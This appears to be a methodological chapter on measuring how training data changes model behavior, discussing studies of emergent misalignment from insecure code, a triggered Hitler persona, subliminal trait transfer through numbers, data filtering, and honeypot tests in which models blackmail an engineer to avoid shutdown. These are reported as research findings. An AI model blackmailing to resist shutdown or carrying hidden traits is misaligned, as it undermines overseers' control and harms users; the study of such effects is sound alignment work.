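Most outcomes so far have been a model's scores on particular texts. Training data can also change what a model does in situations unrelated to those texts. A developer may want to know whether training on careless code makes a model less honest, or whether stories about well-behaved machines make it less likely to give harmful advice. As with general skill at arithmetic, each model has only one such outcome, so the unit is the entire training run. Y(0) is the behavior of the model that the run would have produced without the data.

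### Thousands of answers from one unit

Suppose a developer trains one model with a certain set of documents and another without it, then asks each model 10,000 questions. The model trained with the documents gives harmful answers to 12% of the questions, and the other model to 18%. Treating the 20,000 answers as independent units gives a standard error of 0.5 points for the 6-point difference. This is strong evidence that these two models differ, but it doesn't show that the documents caused the difference, because two training runs with the same recipe would also produce different models.

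If runs of the same recipe vary with a standard deviation of 4 points, the difference between one run and another has a standard error of √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7 points, however many questions the developer asks. The 6-point difference is then about one standard error. With n runs on each side, the standard error is 4 × √(2/n):

| Runs on each side | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7 |
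| 2 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 1.8 |

Testing each model on more questions barely reduces the standard error. With only 500 questions per model, the standard error for a single pair would be about 6.1 instead of 5.7. A trial that gave one school the new arithmetic program and another school the standard one would have the same weakness, even with thousands of pupils in each. Using the same random seed for both runs in a pair reduces the error only if their scores tend to be high or low together.

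A standard deviation of 4 points is realistic for fine-tuning. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned models to reason in Greek. After spending weeks interpreting differences between training sets, they repeated one configuration with three seeds. The models scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on 1,000 questions, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The range, 7.7 points, was larger than every effect of data or recipe they had measured. They calculated that a 90% chance of detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, would require about 11 runs of each configuration, and that an effect of 3.2 points would require about 40. Three runs are too few to measure the variation well, but *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) found a similar standard deviation, about 4.3 points across five seeds, on one of its more variable language tasks.

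Some behaviors vary far more between training runs. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned ten copies of GPT-4.1 on data that included 90 answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography, along with an instruction intended to confine the persona. The instruction failed in one copy, which they left out of the analysis. When they told the others "When roleplaying, be funny!" and asked for their names, some never answered "Hitler" and others did up to 90% of the time, so an average describes the group poorly. Leaving out the failed copy also changes the estimand, since the results then describe only runs in which the instruction worked.

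*Signal and Noise* (2025) calls this kind of variation too expensive to measure for large models. Many of the studies below therefore have one run per condition, and their results are convincing only when the effect is much larger than the likely variation between runs.

### Which cause the comparison data isolate

Repeating the runs does not settle what the control model should train on. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models, including GPT-4o, on requests for code that the assistant answered with insecure code, without warning the user. The models then gave hostile or dangerous answers to questions unrelated to code, a result they called emergent misalignment. They also built two control datasets, which Dubiński and colleagues describe. Each possible control isolates a different cause:

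| Control | Same as in the insecure-code training | Different |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | Starting model | Everything about the fine-tuning |
| Model trained on secure code | Users' requests | Whether the code has security flaws |
| Model trained on insecure code requested for teaching | Assistant's answers | Whether users asked for flaws, for a legitimate purpose |

Neither control dataset led to broad misalignment in the original tests. The third comparison is the most informative because the assistant's answers are identical in both datasets, so the flaws in the code can't be enough to cause broad misalignment on their own. Whether the user asked for flawed code seems to matter. Betley and colleagues suggested that a model can make sense of the teaching examples without assuming malicious intentions. The comparison fits that explanation but does not test it directly.

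Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found that fine-tuning on even secure code somewhat reduced models' alignment scores. They therefore defined emergent misalignment as the difference in scores between a model fine-tuned on insecure code and the same model fine-tuned on secure code. A comparison with the original model would also have counted any side effects of fine-tuning on code. They trained 12 open models on each dataset with two seeds and graded 720 responses per model on a scale from 0 to 10. The difference was statistically significant with both seeds in two models, with one seed in three, and with neither in seven.

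For Llama-3.1-70B, the difference was 0.99 with one seed and 2.06 with the other, and only the second was significant. Each test uses many responses from a single pair of models, so it can't measure how often a new pair would differ, and two seeds give only a rough idea. The two consistent cases were the only post-trained models above 200 billion parameters. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found lower alignment after insecure-code training in all four of its model families, which were also large. Size may therefore influence the effect, but model families differ in other ways too.

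The choice of questions also affects the result. Schreiber and Goldstein note that the original study reported 20% misaligned answers on eight questions selected for showing interesting behavior, but 6% on 48 questions specified in advance. The length of training matters too. After 8 of 40 steps, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the insecure-coding skill, but its alignment did not yet differ significantly from the control's. "Training on insecure code" therefore covers several treatments, which may have different effects.

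An effect can also be absent from the usual tests but appear in others. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the teaching dataset and on secure code, with seven seeds each. Both groups gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the researchers worded the questions like the requests in the teaching dataset, the models trained on that dataset gave 7.1% misaligned answers, while those trained on secure code still gave almost none. This is good evidence that the teaching examples affected GPT-4.1. In GPT-4o, the rate was only 0.3%.

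Mixing in harmless data also hid much of the effect. GPT-4o models trained on a mixture with 90% insecure code gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 25% of the time when instructed to format their answers as a Python string. Training on harmless data afterward removed more of the effect. When GPT-4o was trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 ordinary helpful conversations, the rate of misaligned answers was about 0.1% without the formatting instruction and 0.41% with it.

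### Preferences transmitted through numbers

In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, one model passes a trait to another through data that seem unrelated to the trait. For example, experimenters tell a teacher model to love owls and have it continue sequences of random numbers. They discard any output that contains anything besides correctly formatted numbers. They then fine-tune a student, usually a fresh copy of the same model, on the remaining outputs and ask it to name its favorite animal.

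The experiment needs a control student trained on numbers from a teacher that was given no instruction to love anything, because comparing the student with the untrained model would mix the effect of the teacher's preference with the effect of training on numbers at all. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, used this design with 10,000 examples and five fine-tuning seeds per trait. In Qwen2.5-7B, control students named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of answers about politicians, while students of a teacher told to love Trump named him in about 78%. But students of teachers told to love elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the controls did, and Ministral-8B showed almost no effect for any trait.

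All five students for a given trait trained on the same 10,000 examples. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the seed used to generate the numbers matters much more than the seed used in training. Suppose, for illustration, that the standard deviation is 6 points between datasets and 2 points between training runs on one dataset. The average of five runs on one dataset then has a standard error of √(6² + 2²/5), or 6.1 points. The average of one run on each of five datasets has a standard error of √((6² + 2²)/5), or 2.8 points. When the treatment is randomly generated data, researchers should repeat the data generation as well as the training.

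Nief and colleagues used six data seeds and found that transfer depended heavily on the setting. They fine-tuned a Qwen student of a teacher model that favored wolves, using an instruction that began "You are ChatGPT". The student then mentioned wolves in 97.9% of answers under that instruction, but in only 0.9% under Qwen's default instruction. Transfer also disappeared when they trained all of a model's parameters instead of using LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed.

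The same design can test whether a model passes on skills. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), the teacher had learned to count letters in words and then answered general instructions. A student trained on these answers scored 16.8 percentage points higher in letter counting than the original model. A control student trained with the same prompts, settings and seed, but on the original model's answers, did not improve. The gain therefore came from something in the trained teacher's answers rather than from practice at answering instructions.

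### Teachers and students from different base models

Cloud and colleagues found that transfer through numbers largely required the teacher and student to share a base model. Their explanation was that models with the same starting parameters respond similarly to training, so imitating the teacher's numbers also moves the student toward the teacher's other traits. If any model could learn the preference from the numbers, changing the student's base model would matter less.

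The choice of control matters because the effects across models are small. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) trained OLMo and Qwen on numbers generated by each other for three animals and reported no transfer. Qwen students of a tiger-loving OLMo teacher named tigers in 2.6% of answers, compared with 8.4% for the untrained Qwen. But Qwen's rates fell for all three animals, which suggests that training on OLMo's numbers makes Qwen name these animals less often in general. If a Qwen student of a neutral OLMo teacher had named tigers 1% of the time, 2.6% would be evidence of transfer. The comparison with the untrained Qwen rules out a large effect but could miss a small one.

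Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, gave each student a matched control and varied separately what two base models can have in common. They used small models, mostly with 160 million parameters, so they could afford thousands of fine-tuning runs with different settings. They counted how often a treated student gave its teacher's favorite animal a higher probability than any control student did:

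| Teacher and student | Share of runs above every control | Median increase in those runs, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Between Pythia and OLMo, 774 runs passed this test. If there were no effect, the number would be below about 230 in 95% of cases. Transfer therefore doesn't require a shared base model, though sharing one makes it far stronger. The increases in the last column overstate the typical effect because they cover only the successful runs. Tang and colleagues also observed transfer in Pythia when they trained all of its parameters, so LoRA cannot fully explain the transfer.

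The evidence on starting parameters comes from only a few pretrained models, despite the thousands of fine-tuning runs. Tang and colleagues found that some published models labeled as having different starting parameters in fact had the same ones, so they pretrained two new models and a reproduction of the original. These models are enough to show that transfer can occur, but too few to estimate its average size across pairs of pretraining runs.

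*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports a similar contrast in larger models. After training on a million number sequences from a cat-loving Qwen teacher, a Llama student named cats in a few percent of its answers, up from none in 1,000. Qwen students named cats in 57% to 80% of theirs. Each setting had one seed, but run-to-run variation is unlikely to explain such a large gap between the two models.

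### Removing or adding a whole class of documents

Fine-tuning takes little compute compared with pretraining, where a single run can take weeks on hundreds of processors. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters to test whether filtering the training data could keep them from learning facts related to biological weapons. Their stronger filter removed every document with at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the pretraining documents and 9% of those in a shorter final phase. The control model had the same architecture but trained on unfiltered data.

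Removing documents would also have shortened the training, so the filtered models were trained on some of the remaining text more than once to reach the same 550 billion tokens. The filter also discarded harmless biology. A second program that checked the flagged documents in the final phase approved nearly half of them. The treatment therefore consisted of removing all text with certain vocabulary and replacing it with other text.

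The filtered models scored about as well as chance when they had to judge each possible answer separately, and their performance on unrelated subjects did not noticeably decline. The researchers had excluded questions that models could guess without knowing the subject, because always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original multiple-choice test. The effect also withstood up to 10,000 steps of later training on the missing material. However, the filtered models could still understand and use such information when it appeared in the prompt.

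The error bars in *Deep Ignorance* come from repeated attacks on the same models, so they do not measure how much another pretraining run would differ. A chance difference between runs is still unlikely to explain the loss, because the loss was large, occurred with two versions of the filter, and was concentrated in the filtered subject.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, used a similar design to study texts about AI itself. They compared four models of the same size, asking each to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of imagined situations. One model trained on ordinary web data, and another on data without most discussion of AI. The other two trained on the ordinary data plus about 1% of machine-written documents, in which AI systems behaved either badly or well. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices:

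| Pretraining data | Questions matched to the added documents | Questions without matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31 | 22 |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51 | 40 |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9 | 6 |

Each run took about 20,000 hours of processor time, too much for Tice and colleagues to repeat any. Their error bars therefore show variation between eight ways of formatting the questions, not between runs. If runs varied with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, the fall from 45% to 9% would be more than six standard errors, the fall to 31% about two and a half, and the rise to 51% only about one. So the evidence of an effect is strong for the documents about aligned AI and weak for those about misaligned AI, which also made no difference on the second set of questions. All three comparisons share one control,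 which was built on the unfiltered model from *Deep Ignorance*. If that control run was unusually misaligned, the apparent benefits of filtering and of the documents about aligned AI would both be too large.

Adding documents changed more than the AI behavior described in the training data. It also gave the models more text about AI, in a machine-written style, and changed the order of the data. The model trained on documents about misaligned AI is a better control for these changes because it had about as many added documents, and they covered similar situations. The difference between 51% and 9% therefore comes mostly from how the AI systems in the documents behaved.

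All four models then received the same further training to be helpful and safe, and were instructed to behave that way. After this, the ordinary model chose misaligned actions 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with aligned documents. The model trained with misaligned documents also did better than the ordinary one, although it had done worse earlier. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier to train away. Each condition had only one run, so the reversal could also be due to chance.

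Adding the aligned documents only in the last tenth of training produced most of the benefit, so researchers could use much less compute by repeating just that part from a shared checkpoint, as in the replays of OLMo 2. These repetitions would not show any variation that arises earlier in pretraining.

### Teaching actions, reasons and character

At Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, compared several kinds of additional training data. Their main tests were honeypots, fictional situations that tempt a model to do something like blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved badly in 22% of these:

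| Additional training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Misaligned behavior |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Good behavior in similar situations, about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar situations, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | 3% |
| The same kind of data, about 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas, 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The assistant resisted temptation in every example behind the second and third rows, so the difference between 15% and 3% comes from how it responded. The researchers got the better answers by giving the model extra instructions about values, then removed them before training. Several comparisons that used exactly 8,000 examples per dataset gave similar results, so the number of examples does not explain the difference.

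The advice data differed from the honeypots in several ways at once. The user faced the dilemma instead of the AI, and Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of how the model should behave. Without the rewriting, the rate of misaligned behavior was 19%, close to the original 22%. So changing who faced the dilemma seems to have had little effect by itself, and the quality of the answers accounts for most of the improvement.

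Training on situations similar to the honeypots did not reduce misaligned behavior in a broader automated audit, where the model trained on advice did best. A developer who measured only the honeypots would have judged the largest honeypot dataset and the advice dataset equally effective.

In other experiments, Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI characters, none of them written about the test situations. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. The control skipped this stage, so the treated model also received more training. Training the control on the same amount of neutral text would separate the effect of the content from that of the extra training. In a narrower comparison, adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents reduced misaligned behavior by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Many of these stories portrayed characters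 with good "mental health", but the researchers were unsure whether this mattered or whether any stories about kind and ethical AI would have worked. Training another model on stories without the psychological themes could help answer this.

To test whether the benefit lasted, they also applied the same reinforcement learning to four versions of a smaller Claude model, a baseline and three that had trained on the constitution documents. The baseline became better aligned during this stage, but the other three kept their advantage on the honeypots, on questions about the constitution and in the automated audit.
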